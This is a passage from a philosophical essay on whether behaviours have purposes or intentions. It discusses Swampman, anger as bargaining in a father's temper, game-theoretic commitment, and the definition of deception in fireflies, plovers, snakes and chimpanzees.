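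Papineau used to say something similar, until a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked him whether it would be all right to eat Swamppeople. Papineau suggested that they might be conscious even if they had no beliefs or desires. Sundt-Ohlsen replied that most people think it acceptable to kill cows painlessly, although cows are conscious, because cows don't make plans. On Papineau's theory, Swamppeople wouldn't make plans either. In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman*, Papineau accepts that eating them would be wrong, because what matters morally is the role that beliefs and desires play, whichever states play it. He now says that his theory concerns only the actual world, where the states that play this role all have a history of selection. An imaginary creature in which other states play it is no more a counterexample to his theory than an imaginary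 liquid that looks and tastes like water is to the claim that water is H2O.

Peter Schulte objected that the comparison with water fails. Being made of H2O explains why water behaves as it does, but a state's history doesn't explain what the state can do now, as the Swampman case shows. Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, answers that history instead explains why the same features occur together in so many unrelated animals. Swallows, bats and dragonflies all have sharp senses and can swoop, because selection shaped them to catch insects in the air. Similarly, animals that represent their surroundings can usually recognise a thing from many angles and adjust their responses by learning, because selection has repeatedly favoured fitting behaviour to circumstances.

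This is a good reason for biologists to classify animals that represent things according to their history. It is a much weaker reason to deny that Swampman has thoughts, and Papineau concedes that we can usefully analyse representation without mentioning history. Some philosophers leave history out entirely. Nanay, for instance, proposes that a trait has the function of doing whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness if the trait did it, so Swampman's heart would have the function of pumping from its first beat. Critics have attacked this account heavily, and a function in this sense does not explain why the trait exists.

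Suppose Swampman gets into a quarrel on his first evening and raises a fist. Raising a fist may have an adaptive function in other people, and Papineau remarks that our knuckles have arguably evolved for hitting. Swampman's raised fist has no such function. On Millikan's theory he has no intentions, so he doesn't intend to threaten anyone, and Davidson would have agreed.

Yet Swampman lowers his fist when the other man backs away. If the man hasn't seen the fist, Swampman shouts instead, and if somebody asks him why, he says that he wanted to frighten the man. Treating him as wanting this predicts what he will do, so he passes Dennett's test, and Heyes and Dickinson's tests don't depend on where a belief or desire came from. Some of his reasons may be peculiar, since any old insult he seems to remember was directed at Davidson. But it seems right to say that he intends to threaten, even though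 he has no ancestors. If so, intention and adaptive function could each exist without the other, since a blink can have an adaptive function without being intended.

### Vague purposes

Rosenberg (2013) draws a more sweeping conclusion from Fodor's argument. He would sooner give up the idea that thoughts have definite contents than give up Darwin. He also thinks that nature contains no purposes, only chains of causes that look purposive to us. But if Sober is right about causes, we don't have to choose between Darwin and definite contents. Selection answers some questions about function and leaves others open.

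The open questions would be more damaging if purposes had to be precise, but human purposes often aren't. When someone goes to the kitchen for something to eat, there may be no fact about whether they want bread or soup until they open the cupboard. They still have a purpose, which only food would satisfy. Similarly, the angry man may want his brother to back off without it being settled whether agreeing, going quiet or leaving the room would count.

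The philosopher Bergman argues that the frog's signal is indeterminate in a similar way, more like a vague word than a meaningless one, and that this would explain why philosophers still disagree about it. He also thinks this indeterminacy is unlikely to extend to human beliefs and desires. One reason to agree is that we can often test people further. If a man says he wants his brother to back off, we can see whether he calms down when his brother goes quiet but doesn't agree. We can't test the frog this way to find out whether it wants flies or small dark things, because it can't tell a convincing pellet from a fly.

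So this kind of vagueness isn't a reason to deny that a behaviour has a purpose. A better reason would be evidence that the supposed benefit never made a difference to the animals that had it, or that the behaviour would have spread just as well without it.

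## Temper as a test case

A father wants to talk honestly and peacefully with his teenage son, but is afraid he will lose control and start making threats. He calmly asks the son to do something, and the son ignores him. After the third request the father shouts that there will be trouble if he has to ask again, and the son does as he is told. The father is sorry afterwards and says he just lost his temper. He may be sincere, but he tends to lose it when calm talk isn't getting him what he wants, and rarely otherwise.

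He knew he was making a threat, so by Anscombe's test he probably made it intentionally. Whether he made it in order to be obeyed is harder to say.

When a man's angry shouting gets him obeyed, those who see organisms as adaptation-executers would say he needn't have wanted to be obeyed. Dennett would say he did want it if assuming so predicts his outbursts better than assuming only that he was furious. For Davidson, Millikan, and Heyes and Dickinson, whether he intended it depends on whether the thought of being obeyed made him shout. Searle would add that he must be able to become conscious of this aim, while people who speak of algorithmic intent think the timing of the outbursts is enough for intent.

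Most of these answers depend on what sets off anger and what stops it, and psychologists have studied both.

### Anger as bargaining

The psychologist Aaron Sell, working with Tooby and Cosmides, proposed that anger evolved to make other people treat the angry person better. In this *recalibrational theory*, we give each person's welfare a certain weight when their interests conflict with ours. *The grammar of anger* (Sell, Sznycer and colleagues, 2017) calls this weight a welfare tradeoff ratio. If my ratio towards you is one half, I will make you lose 2 so that I gain 1, but I won't make you lose 9 so that I gain 4, because 4 is less than half of 9.

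According to the theory, an episode of anger goes like this:

1. You estimate from someone's behaviour how much weight they give to your welfare.
2. You compare this with the weight you feel entitled to from that person.
3. If it is too low, you get angry, and you threaten to harm them or to stop helping them.
4. You calm down once they seem to give you more weight. An apology can be enough, even if it comes with no compensation.

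Suppose I ruin your silk scarf. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *Anger* points out that you would feel little or no anger if I had used it to stop my child bleeding to death, but plenty if I had used it to wipe ketchup off my face. You lose the scarf either way, but in the second case you also learn that I hardly care about you.

The son who ignores three requests has likewise shown his father how little those requests matter to him. The father can threaten to punish him, or to stop giving him lifts and money, and both are ways of bargaining, according to the theory. The father's angry face may also help him bargain, as Sell, Tooby and Cosmides (2014) propose that the muscles we contract in anger are the ones that make us look stronger.

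None of this requires the father to intend to bargain. UC Santa Barbara's press release, *UCSB Study Links Strength and Beauty to Anger, Pro-War Attitudes*, calls anger a "nonconscious bargaining system". Sell and colleagues add that quantities like the welfare tradeoff ratio are not beliefs or intentions in the ordinary sense. On their theory, his anger could serve to get him better treatment while he was aware only of being ignored.

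### Evidence from strength, insults and monkeys

If anger is for bargaining, it should come more easily to people who have more power to harm or help others. In 2009 Sell, Tooby and Cosmides tested this on American students. They measured men's strength with weight-lifting machines, a grip meter, the size of the flexed biceps, and ratings by the men themselves and by other people. Stronger men were more prone to anger, had been in more fights, felt entitled to better treatment, and reported winning more conflicts. Women who thought themselves more attractive were also more prone to anger.

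Sell, Hone and Pound (2012), in *The Importance of Physical Strength to Human Males*, later compared the effects of chest and leg strength in the 2009 data. Among people with equally strong legs, those whose chest press was one standard deviation stronger (a measure of how much people typically differ) scored about 0.33 standard deviations higher on anger, on average. For leg strength the figure was only 0.02. The difference fits the theory, since arms matter more than legs in most fights. But the chest result had a p-value of 0.08, above the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance. Sell and his colleagues also report that stronger men were angrier or more aggressive in samples from India, the Aka of the Central African Republic and the Tsimane of Bolivia.

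Attempts to repeat the strength findings have had mixed results. In *Anthropometric Correlates of Human Anger*, Price, Dunn and colleagues used a body scanner to measure 118 people, mostly undergraduates at an English university. Among the 40 men aged 18 to 23, the correlation between upper-body size and proneness to anger was 0.43, which is fairly strong. But when they included all 56 men, the number of significant correlations between muscle and their three measures of anger fell from twelve to two. They left out the older participants only after seeing few of the expected effects in the full sample, so the result for younger men is weaker evidence than it looks. The muscular men also hadn't been in significantly more fights. In another study, people's proneness to anger was unrelated to their build.

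The finding about women has replicated less well. Price and colleagues found that young women who rated themselves more attractive than other women were somewhat more prone to anger, but the women's actual measurements were mostly unrelated to their anger. Three other samples, with 490 women in all, showed no significant link between how attractive the women thought they were and how angry they tended to get.

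Even if the link with strength is real, it may not come from selection. Price and colleagues mention that angry men might spend more time in the gym. A strong boy might also learn that people give in when he is angry, and any function his outbursts had would then come from what he learned as a child.

The evidence about what makes people angry is stronger. *The grammar of anger* reports 23 experiments in the United States, Australia, Turkey, Romania, India and among the Shuar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon. People read about somebody harming them and said how angry they would be. In all six places they expected to be angrier when the harm was large, when the offender gained little from it, and when the offender knew whom he was harming.

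Righi and Silva Júnior (2025), in *Comparing predictions of anger in conflict situations*, repeated these experiments with 225 people in Brazil. In one story, a man jumps the queue for a public telephone and makes you miss your bus. Participants then learned that his call had saved him either 5,000 reais or 5 reais, and rated how their anger changed on a scale from −3 (much less angry) to +3 (much angrier). The average was −0.86 for those told 5,000 reais and −0.04 for those told 5 reais. The difference is 0.55 standard deviations, a moderate effect.

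In another story, a classmate puts a cockroach in your lunch. People who learned that he knew whose lunch it was became angrier, by 1.67 on average, while the anger of those who learned that he didn't know hardly changed. The difference between the two groups was 1.37 standard deviations, which is very large.

The harm in these stories might also have seemed worse when the offender had no good reason for it. Quillien, Tooby and Cosmides (2023), in *Rational inferences about social valuation*, dealt with this by keeping the total amounts of money the same. Across two studies, 200 Americans watched imaginary partners choose twice between taking money and letting the participant have some. All the selfish partners took $60 in total and cost the participant $35, but one took a single dollar when the participant could have had $35, whereas another would have had to give up a large sum to be generous.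 Participants were angrier at partners whose choices showed that they cared less about them.

These findings are good evidence that anger depends on how much we think other people value us. They are weaker evidence that the function of anger is to change how much they value us, because we would expect the same results if anger were a response to being slighted. The studies also used imagined losses, such as a missed bus or a lost lunch, rather than real ones.

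Infant monkeys also get their way by making a fuss. Stuart Semple and colleagues studied rhesus macaque infants that cried when their mothers wouldn't let them nurse. According to Discover's *When Baby Monkeys Throw Public Temper Tantrums, Moms Often Give In*, the mothers gave in 39 per cent of the time with no bystanders, but 81 per cent of the time when dominant monkeys from outside the family were nearby. The mothers had good reason to be careful, since bystanders were about 35 times more likely to attack mother and infant when the infant was crying, according to Live Science's *Crying Baby Monkeys Get on Everyone's Nerves*.

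An infant that cries therefore makes it risky for its mother to refuse, although the bystanders would do the harm. But these figures describe the mothers' behaviour, and the infants may simply cry whenever they want milk and can't have it, and succeed more often in some company than in others. We would have better evidence that they were trying to pressure their mothers if they cried harder when dangerous monkeys were near, and stopped doing so once it no longer worked.

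### A temper that can't be reined in

The economists Thomas Schelling and Robert Frank gave another reason why a temper might be useful. Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain an advantage in bargaining by making themselves unable to back down. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), Frank applied this to emotions. Carrying out a threat often does a person more harm than good, so a threat is more believable from someone who flies into a rage than from someone who weighs up the consequences.

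Suppose the father has told his son to stay in, and the son is thinking of going out anyway. If he goes, the father can let it pass or fly into a rage that makes the whole week miserable for both of them. The numbers, which are invented, show how good each outcome is for each of them:

| What happens | Father | Son |
|---|---|---|
| The son stays in | 5 | 0 |
| The son goes out and the father lets it pass | 0 | 3 |
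| The son goes out and the father flies into a rage | −2 | −4 |

Once the son has gone out, a father who calculates will let it pass, because 0 is better than −2. The son can predict this, so he goes out, and the father gets 0. A father who can't control his temper will rage even though it makes things worse for him. If the son knows this, he stays in, because 0 is better than −4, and the father gets 5 without losing his temper.

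The son may stay in even if his father isn't certain to fly into a rage. If the chance of a rage is *p*, the son can expect 3(1 − *p*) − 4*p*, or 3 − 7*p*, from going out. He will stay in if this is less than 0, which is when *p* is more than 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

Sometimes the son will go out whatever happens, perhaps because he has a temper of his own, and then the father loses 2 by raging and gains nothing. If the son does this on a fraction *q* of occasions and otherwise stays in, the father's average result is 5(1 − *q*) − 2*q*, or 5 − 7*q*. He does better than the calculating father as long as *q* is less than 5/7. So a temper can be beneficial on average even if it often does harm, and natural selection could favour it for that reason.

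*Anger and Punishment* (Wiegman 2014) makes a similar point. If we punished wrongdoers only when it did some good, they could buy their way out by offering us a greater benefit. One man, for example, offered $19 million for leniency before his sentencing for a Ponzi scheme. We deter people better if they expect us to punish them for what they did, whatever we might gain by letting them off.

Wiegman thinks that people are motivated in this way. He imagines that an official secretly fakes a murderer's execution. The murderer has reformed, will never kill again, and lives a prosperous life under another name. Everyone else believes she is dead, so her case deters other people. Many of us would still find it galling that she got away with it.

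Experiments with the ultimatum game show something similar. One player offers the other a share of a sum of money, and if the second player refuses, neither gets anything. De Sousa (2006), in *Restoring Emotion's Bad Rep*, notes that people will give up surprisingly large sums to punish a very unfair offer. Low offers also make people angry, according to *Explaining the sex difference in depression with a unified bargaining model*. If the players won't deal with each other again, a refusal can't get the second player a better offer, so someone who cared only about money would accept. But people may refuse simply because they dislike unfairness, and we needn't suppose that they refuse because having a temper was once advantageous.

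### Whether a threat can be both intended and believable

If Schelling and Frank are right, the father's threat works partly because he doesn't choose whether to carry it out. It would then be less effective if he were consciously using it to make his son obey. By Anscombe's test, he can't go on shouting in order to be obeyed once he accepts that it won't work, so a determined son only has to hold out until his father accepts this. But if the father is shouting out of fury at being ignored, he can go on, because his son has already ignored him and can't change that now.

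On the recalibrational theory, anger depends on how much bargaining power the angry person has, and so on what his anger can achieve. This theory could be right alongside the theory that anger is useful because it makes people disregard the harm to themselves, although the two seem to conflict. A person's strength might affect how easily he gets angry, while the harm he risks by staying angry has little effect on him once he has started. On both theories, he would also calm down when the other person gives in, because otherwise nobody would have a reason to give in.

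The father could fake his rage, since the effect depends on what his son believes. But this would work only as long as the son couldn't tell the difference, and a father who is really furious has no pretence to hide. Von Hippel and Trivers used the same reasoning to explain why people might deceive themselves.

The father's threat is believable because he won't stop shouting when it no longer benefits him. I don't think we can explain this by giving him an unconscious intention, hidden from him so that his son won't discover it. If a hidden aim makes him stop whenever shouting does him too much harm, his son can learn this by watching him, whether or not the father knows it himself.

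However, people can intentionally put themselves in a position where they can't back down. The father might tell the whole family what he will do if the boy goes out, or deliberately think about old insults until he is angry. He would then intend the threat but have little choice about carrying it out. So an intention weakens the threat only if the father would have to maintain that intention to carry the threat out.

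### Doubts about whether anger is an adaptation

Both theories assume that selection favoured anger for its effects on other people. To support this assumption, Sell and colleagues cite evidence that children blind from birth make normal angry faces, which they can't have learned by watching. This suggests that the expression is innate, but it doesn't show what anger is for.

The American philosopher Owen Flanagan thinks that anger, or something like it, may be an adaptation in the historical sense but probably isn't one in the "modern history sense". This seems close to the point about penguins' flippers, since anger may have lost a function it once had. Violence does seem to have become less common. Sell, Hone and Pound report that in some foraging societies, fights between men have caused more than 30 per cent of male deaths on average, whereas homicide caused 0.8 per cent of male deaths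 in the United States in 2007. They think strength still affects men's minds much more than it should in a world with police and courts. Flanagan could accept this, since a mechanism can keep working after selection stops favouring it.

He also denies that anger is a good disposition for anyone who cares about happiness or goodness, even if it is an adaptation. De Sousa argues similarly about emotions in general. He accepts Millikan's account of function, but denies that what an emotion is for must be good for the person who has it. He compares a new mother to Titania in *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, who wakes under a spell and falls in love with a man with an ass's head. The mother's love for her child feels like her own, but it serves to replicate her genes, and she needn't care about that. Similarly, the father wants an honest talk with his son, and each time his anger makes his son obey,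 that talk becomes harder to have.

De Sousa also warns against assuming that everybody will end up with a trait if it is adaptive. Some traits help only when few people have them, and temper could easily be one of these. In the example of the father and son, being unable to back down helps if the other person can back down, but if neither can, both suffer. Selection might therefore produce a mixture of hot-tempered and calm people, and there would be no reason to think that mixture was the best for anybody.

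### How to tell whether an outburst is intended

The obvious test is whether the father stops shouting once it no longer does him any good. But we learn little if he stops when his son apologises, because the recalibrational theory predicts that anger will stop then even if he has no intention. We need situations in which he gets what he says he wanted but nothing happens that would normally calm people down, or in which something calming happens but he doesn't get what he says he wanted.

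For example, suppose the father has been shouting at his son to clean the garage.

- The son says he is sorry, and plainly means it, but doesn't clean the garage. If the father was shouting to get the garage cleaned, he still has a reason to go on. If the shouting is only an effect of his anger, he will probably calm down.
- The son cleans the garage but sneers while he does it. A father who wanted only a clean garage can stop shouting, while one who is angry at not being respected probably won't.

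The father might be shouting in order to get respect. These cases would show that he cares more about respect than about the garage, but not whether he is aiming at it. To find out, we could look at what he does when shouting stops getting him respect. Suppose the son becomes cold and starts spending his evenings elsewhere. If the father notices this and tries something else, such as asking a relative the boy admires to talk to him, we have some reason to think that respect was his goal. If he keeps shouting and regrets it every time, he is more like a chick chasing a bowl that moves away.

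It also matters which reasons can make the father hold back. People who say they couldn't control themselves sometimes calm down at once when the telephone rings or a neighbour comes to the door. This shows that they have more control than they admit, but it isn't conclusive, since a mechanism for bargaining ought to make people less angry in front of someone stronger, and perhaps in front of a neighbour whose good opinion they need. Holding back for a reason that our ancestors never had would be better evidence. If the father never shouts when he knows his phone is recording, because he is in a custody case, his beliefs about the consequences of shouting are affecting whether he shouts.

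Finally, we can see what the father does when he has a better way of getting what he wants. Suppose he finds that his son does the chores without argument if they agree on a list every Sunday. If he had been shouting to get the chores done, he should now have little reason to shout. If he still loses his temper about a chore that the boy has agreed to do tomorrow, the shouting was probably not a means of getting chores done. It may still have begun as one and become a habit, as lever-pressing did for the rats after long training. To rule this out, we would need to know how he behaved when his son was small.

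## Defensive and deceptive signals

A father who fakes rage wants his son to believe something false. A cat that raises its fur at a strange dog also gives a false impression of its size, but it may not know how big it looks. Whether the cat is deceiving the dog depends partly on whether deceiving requires an intention to deceive.

Philosophers who write about people have usually held that deception requires an intention to mislead, because that intention seems to separate a liar from somebody who is honestly mistaken. But biologists also speak of deception by insects and flowers, which presumably don't intend anything. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, argue that one definition should cover all these cases, partly because it can be hard to tell whether a monkey's trick is intentional, and we should be able to call it deception without settling that.

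### The firefly's answer

Male fireflies of the genus *Photinus* flash as they fly over a meadow. A female on the ground flashes back, and the male comes down to mate with her. Female fireflies of another genus, *Photuris*, give the same answer, and when a male comes down they eat him.

This looks like one of the clearest cases of deception in nature, but it is hard to say why. The reason may lie in the information that the answer gives the male. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a male flies over 10,000 patches of grass. A mate is sitting on 500 of them (5 per cent), a predator is on 100 (1 per cent), and the rest are empty. Both kinds of female answer 90 per cent of the time, so the male gets 450 answers from mates and 90 from predators. After an answer, the chance of a mate is about 83 per cent (450 in 540) and the chance of a predator is about 17 per cent (90 in 540).

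The answering flash therefore makes a mate and a predator each about 17 times as likely as before. The philosopher Brian Skyrms held that a signal carries misinformation if it makes the true state of affairs less likely or a false one more likely. By this definition, a predator's flash carries misinformation because it makes a mate more likely when no mate is there. But so does a mate's flash, because it makes a predator more likely when no predator is there. Misinformation alone therefore doesn't distinguish the predator's flash from the mate's.

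Don Fallis and Peter Lewis proposed that a deceptive signal benefits its sender by making the receiver's probabilities less accurate. Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, points out that on this proposal the predatory firefly is not deceiving anyone. We can check this with the Brier score, a standard measure of inaccuracy. It is the sum of the squared gaps between each probability and the truth (1 for what is so, 0 for what isn't), so lower scores are more accurate. If a predator is on the patch, the male's score is 0.05² + 0.99² + 0.94², or about 1.87, before the answer and 0.83² + 0.83², or about 1.39, after it. The predator's flash has made the male's probabilities more accurate, mainly by ruling out an empty patch, even though the predator still eats him.

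### What makes the answer deceptive

These calculations leave out why the female flashes and why the male comes down. One way to include these reasons is to ask who benefits. According to the biologists William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki, an animal deceives another if the other responds to its signal in a way that benefits the sender and would be appropriate if the signal meant X, but X is false. Birch objects that almost any response is appropriate to some imaginable meaning. Fleeing from an alarm call would be appropriate if the call meant that a carload of poachers was coming, but the absence of poachers doesn't make the call deceptive.

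Skyrms thought that misinformation counts as deception if it is sent systematically and benefits the sender at the receiver's expense. The word "systematically" excludes accidents, and *Photuris* females meet this condition because they regularly eat the males they attract. Skyrms added that it matters little whether the receiver loses. But a female that answers a male and mates with him also sends misinformation in Skyrms's sense and regularly benefits from it, so if the male's loss doesn't matter, she is deceiving him too. Requiring a loss, however, would mean that no animal can deceive another for the other's benefit, as people do when they tell white lies.

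Birch thinks some animals do this. Adult pied babblers, birds of southern Africa that live in family groups, give a "purr" call when they bring food to the nest. By 14 days old, the nestlings have learned to associate the call with food, and they learn it faster if experimenters play a recording of it at every feed. Soon after the young leave the nest, adults also purr when they have no food, including in the minutes after an alarm call. The young birds come to the adult, and so move away from the predator.

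On Birch's definition, a signal is deceptive if it exploits the receiver as part of the sender's strategy. The receiver responds as it does because that response benefits it in some other situation, which the signal makes more likely, and the sender's strategy has lasted partly because receivers respond this way. A *Photinus* male comes down to the predator because coming down has led earlier males to mates, and the predator's strategy has lasted because males come down to it. A mate who answers him isn't exploiting him, because his response benefits him in the situation he is in. The young babblers respond to the purr because responding has led to food. The adult has no food, so the purr is deceptive, although it may save their lives.

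This handles the firefly well, but Birch defined only deceptive *signals*. A stick insect sends no signal to a bird that takes it for a twig, at least if a signal is something that receivers have evolved to respond to. Some passionflowers grow structures that look like the eggs of a butterfly whose caterpillars eat the plants, and the butterflies avoid plants that seem to have eggs already. Artiga and Paternotte's definition covers these cases too, because it counts something as deceptive if it has the function of misinforming another creature and succeeds. A capuchin monkey that gives an alarm after mistaking a bush for a predator isn't deceiving its companions, since such calls spread because they accompanied real predators often enough. Krstić thinks the functional account is the best theory of deception we have, partly because it doesn't require signals.

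Birch objected to this account as well, because if misinforming a creature just means making something false more likely, an honest signal that covers two situations will count as deceptive. Artiga and Paternotte replied in *Deception as Mimicry* (2023) that a deceptive signal must have the function of producing a state that *represents* something false, which it does by resembling something else. Monarch and viceroy butterflies look alike and both taste unpleasant. A bird that sees one can't tell which it is, but it needn't represent anything falsely, so neither butterfly is deceiving it.

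This reply works for the firefly only if the state that the flash produces in the male represents a mate, rather than "a mate or a predator". On Millikan's theory it does, because coming down has benefited males only when there was a mate, just as diving at a splash has benefited beavers only when there was danger. The improved definition therefore depends on a theory of what inner states represent. This dependence seems acceptable, since it is hard to see how anyone could be deceived without getting something wrong.

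Another worry is that deception may never last long enough to have a function. If predators were as common as mates in the example, half of all answers would come from predators, and males that ignored answers might do better. Receivers also evolve ways to detect the trick, and senders evolve better tricks. Artiga and Paternotte reply that function depends on recent selection, and that a trait can be an adaptation even if it benefits its owners only while it is fairly rare. They compare such traits with lying, which has survived in every human society even though a society where everybody lied might collapse.

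### Getting food and meaning to mislead

In extending the functional account to people, Krstić distinguishes the function of a deceptive behaviour from the benefit it brings. The *Photuris* female's flash has the function of misleading males, and the benefit is food. She flashes to get food, not in order to mislead, and needn't know that the males take her for a mate. Krstić calls her *deceptive* but not *deceitful*, because a deceitful creature intends to mislead.

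Krstić's other main example is the western hog-nosed snake. When a predator threatens it, it behaves like a venomous snake, and if that fails, it plays dead and gives off a smell of decay. It benefits by misleading predators into leaving it alone. If it also fools a passing animal that would never have eaten it, the snake gains nothing, but Krstić still counts this as deception rather than an accident, because the function of playing dead is to mislead.

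He thinks people are often in the firefly's position. His examples include the Venetian women who used belladonna and a television presenter who wears make-up to look younger. One could object that the presenter must indirectly intend to mislead viewers about his age, just as a man who blows up a bus to kill his wife also intends the deaths of the other passengers. But the bomber knows that the others will die, while the presenter may not have realised that his make-up will mislead viewers.

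Krstić assumes that a behaviour's function is its nearest useful effect. Someone else could say that the firefly's flash is for luring males and that misleading them is only the means. This difference hardly matters for the firefly, since her flash lures males only by misleading them, but it matters more for the cat. Dogs may back off because the cat's raised fur makes them overestimate its size, or because it reliably signals that the cat is about to fight. The display is deceptive only in the first case, and we would have to look at the display's history to tell which it is.

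I think these accounts show that a creature can deceive without intending to, but they are less successful at unifying human and animal deception. Artiga and Paternotte say that a lie gets its function from the speaker's intention, and a firefly's flash from selection. "Function" then covers both intended and evolved functions, which we have been trying to keep apart, and we still have to ask which kind a particular signal has.

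### Orders of intentionality

An animal that intends something by its signal might intend only that others do something, or it might intend them to believe something. Dennett offered a way of classifying these possibilities in his 1983 paper *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology*, which applies the intentional stance to the calls of vervet monkeys. Here is how it works for a monkey that gives the leopard call:

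- **Zero order:** Seeing a leopard agitates the monkey, and the agitation makes it call. It has no beliefs or desires about the others.
- **First order:** It wants the others to run into the trees.
- **Second order:** It wants the others to *believe* that there is a leopard.
- **Third order:** It wants the others to believe that it *wants* them to run into the trees.

The order goes up by one each time the animal has a belief or desire about another belief or desire. Deceit in Krstić's sense requires at least the second order, because a deceitful creature wants somebody to have a false belief. The firefly is probably at order zero. A first-order animal could want a predator to leave, and mislead it into leaving, without thinking about what the predator believes.

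Dennett thought we should prefer the lowest order that explains what an animal does. In *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, Bennett (1990) asked what evidence could take us from the first order to the second. If the call always makes the others climb trees, the monkey's desire that they climb is enough to explain it. But suppose the others can respond to the news of a leopard in many ways, such as climbing, keeping still or taking another path, and the monkey calls whenever any of these would be useful. The only thing these occasions have in common is that the others can act sensibly on the information that a leopard is near. Bennett thought this would justify the second-order claim, and that without language we couldn't get any closer to proving it.

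A well-known story about a vervet monkey suggests how a second-order claim could fail. Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth, who studied vervets in Kenya, described a low-ranking male called Kitui who gave leopard alarms when a strange male tried to join his group. The alarms kept the newcomer in his tree. But Kitui then climbed down and walked across open ground, still calling, which was a poor strategy if he wanted the newcomer to believe a leopard was nearby. He may simply have learned that the call keeps rivals away.

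### The plover's broken wing

Many birds that nest on the ground drag a wing as if it were broken when a predator comes near their eggs or chicks. Biologists have recorded this display in 285 species from 52 families. One old explanation was that the bird is torn between fleeing and attacking and goes into a sort of convulsion, which should make it flap about in any direction. Dennett remarked at a workshop that such birds were only performing an innate routine, and this prompted the psychologist Carolyn Ristau to test whether they wanted to lead intruders away.

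Ristau worked with piping plovers on an island off Virginia. A person walked near a bird's eggs or chicks, sometimes following the bird when it displayed and sometimes not, while an observer filmed. Birds often moved before they began to display. In all 13 cases in which a bird flew to its new position, it ended up closer to the intruder, and in 11 it was also closer to the centre of the intruder's view. In 44 of 45 displays, following the bird to where it stopped would have taken the intruder further from the eggs or chicks.

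The birds also responded to what the intruder did:

| What the intruder did | What the plover did | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Did not follow | Stopped displaying and came back towards the intruder | 17 of 31 |
| Did not follow | Went on displaying, or displayed more intensely | 9 of 31 |
| Did not follow | Something else, usually flying to its chicks | 5 of 31 |
| Followed | Did not come back towards the intruder | 5 of 5 |

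In Ristau's photographs and films, displaying birds look back over their shoulders at the intruder. These observations make the convulsion theory hard to believe, since a bird that is partly trying to escape wouldn't fly towards the danger 13 times out of 13.

It is less clear that the plover wants to lead the intruder away. The same behaviour could result from a few innate rules that make the bird move into the intruder's view, flap while moving away from the nest, and go back and start again if the intruder falls behind. Ristau points to other signs of flexibility. Plovers gave the display on only 40 per cent of the occasions when someone approached a nest with eggs. Killdeer, a close relative, rarely display to cows, which trample eggs but don't eat them, and may lunge at the cow's face instead. Still, selection could have supplied a different rule for each kind of animal.

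Ristau also showed that plovers learn about intruders. Two people in different clothes walked past a nest, 12 to 32 metres away. One of them then walked up to the nest and stood over it, usually about twice. When both walked past at a distance again, the birds were significantly more agitated by the one who had come close. An innate rule can't specify which person is dangerous, but a bird could learn whom to fear and still respond to that person by fixed rules. The result therefore doesn't show what the display is meant to achieve.

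To rule out the explanation that the bird is only following rules, we would have to change what the display achieves, as Hershberger did when he arranged for chicks to reach a food bowl only by walking away from it. An intruder could walk towards the nest whenever the bird displays, and turn back whenever it does something else, such as sitting on bare sand as though on eggs, which plovers also do. A bird that displays to lead people away should gradually stop displaying to this intruder and try sitting on the sand instead. A bird that keeps displaying, even though the intruder gets closer to the eggs each time, is probably following a rule.

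Experimenters could also test where the bird believes its chicks are. Ristau played recorded distress calls to parents from a hidden speaker. One parent searched from the air above the speaker for more than 15 minutes, then flew straight to a place where another speaker had played calls a few days earlier and searched there. It seems to have remembered hearing a chick there. If plovers that have just heard a chick call from an unusual place lead intruders away from that place, their displays depend on where they believe the chicks are.

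Passing these tests would put the plover at the first order, with a desire that the intruder go elsewhere. There is some evidence against placing it at the second order. When the intruder doesn't follow, the bird walks back normally or flies back, in full view, which it couldn't do with a broken wing. Ristau finds this perplexing, but we would expect it if the bird has learned or inherited a way of making predators follow it and has no idea that they follow because they think it is hurt.

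### Snakes that play dead

The hog-nosed snake's act has a similar flaw. A limp snake turned the right way up will often roll onto its back again, as no dead snake would. But it does respond somewhat to its audience. Gordon Burghardt and Harry Greene reported in 1988 that newly hatched hog-nosed snakes took longer to recover from playing dead when a person stood nearby and stared at them than when the person looked away, and recovered soonest when nobody was there. A stuffed owl also delayed their recovery.

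The snake may wait until nobody is looking because eyes pointing at it keep it frightened or rigid for longer. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the snake wants the predator to go on believing it is dead. The snakes had only just hatched, so they could have learned little about what a predator can see. Selection could easily have favoured this response, because predators staring at a snake are the ones most likely to attack it.

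Ristau tested whether plovers respond to where a person is looking. Two people took turns walking along the same path, 15 to 25 metres from the dunes, and sitting down opposite the nest. One looked towards the dunes and the other out to sea. The plovers stayed off their nests longer for the person looking towards the dunes. But that person's head and body also faced the nest, so the birds might have been responding to a face rather than to what the person could see.

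Experimenters could test whether a snake playing dead is responding only to eyes or also to whether it can be seen by putting a stuffed owl behind a screen. With clear plastic, the snake and the owl would be visible to each other. A one-way mirror would be more revealing, but only if the snake had first been on both sides and could have learned that an animal can see through it from one side without being seen from the other. If snakes then stayed limp longer in front of a mirror that might hide a watcher, no simple response to eyes could explain it. I would be surprised if they did. Playing dead could still be goal-directed at the first order, which experimenters could test by seeing whether a snake stops doing it for a predator that attacks only when the snake goes limp.

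### Chimpanzees that warn the uninformed

A warning call helps others only if it changes what they know, so warnings are a good place to look for second-order intention. Many birds and mammals give alarm calls only when others are present, according to *Information transfer efficiency differs in wild chimpanzees and bonobos*. This suggests that the calls are for the others' benefit and not just cries of fear. It doesn't show that the caller thinks about what the others know, and the paper notes that most studies leave that question open.

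In 2012 Catherine Crockford and her colleagues placed model vipers beside paths used by wild chimpanzees in the Budongo Forest in Uganda, and recorded who had seen the snake and who had been close enough to hear earlier calls. Chimpanzees were more likely to call when they were with companions who had neither seen the snake nor heard a call than when all their companions already knew about it. The usual call was a soft "hoo". *Chimpanzee quiet hoo variants differ according to context* distinguishes the "alert hoos" that chimpanzees give on seeing hidden threats from the hoos they give while resting. Chimpanzees search more after hearing alert hoos from a hidden speaker than after hearing resting hoos.

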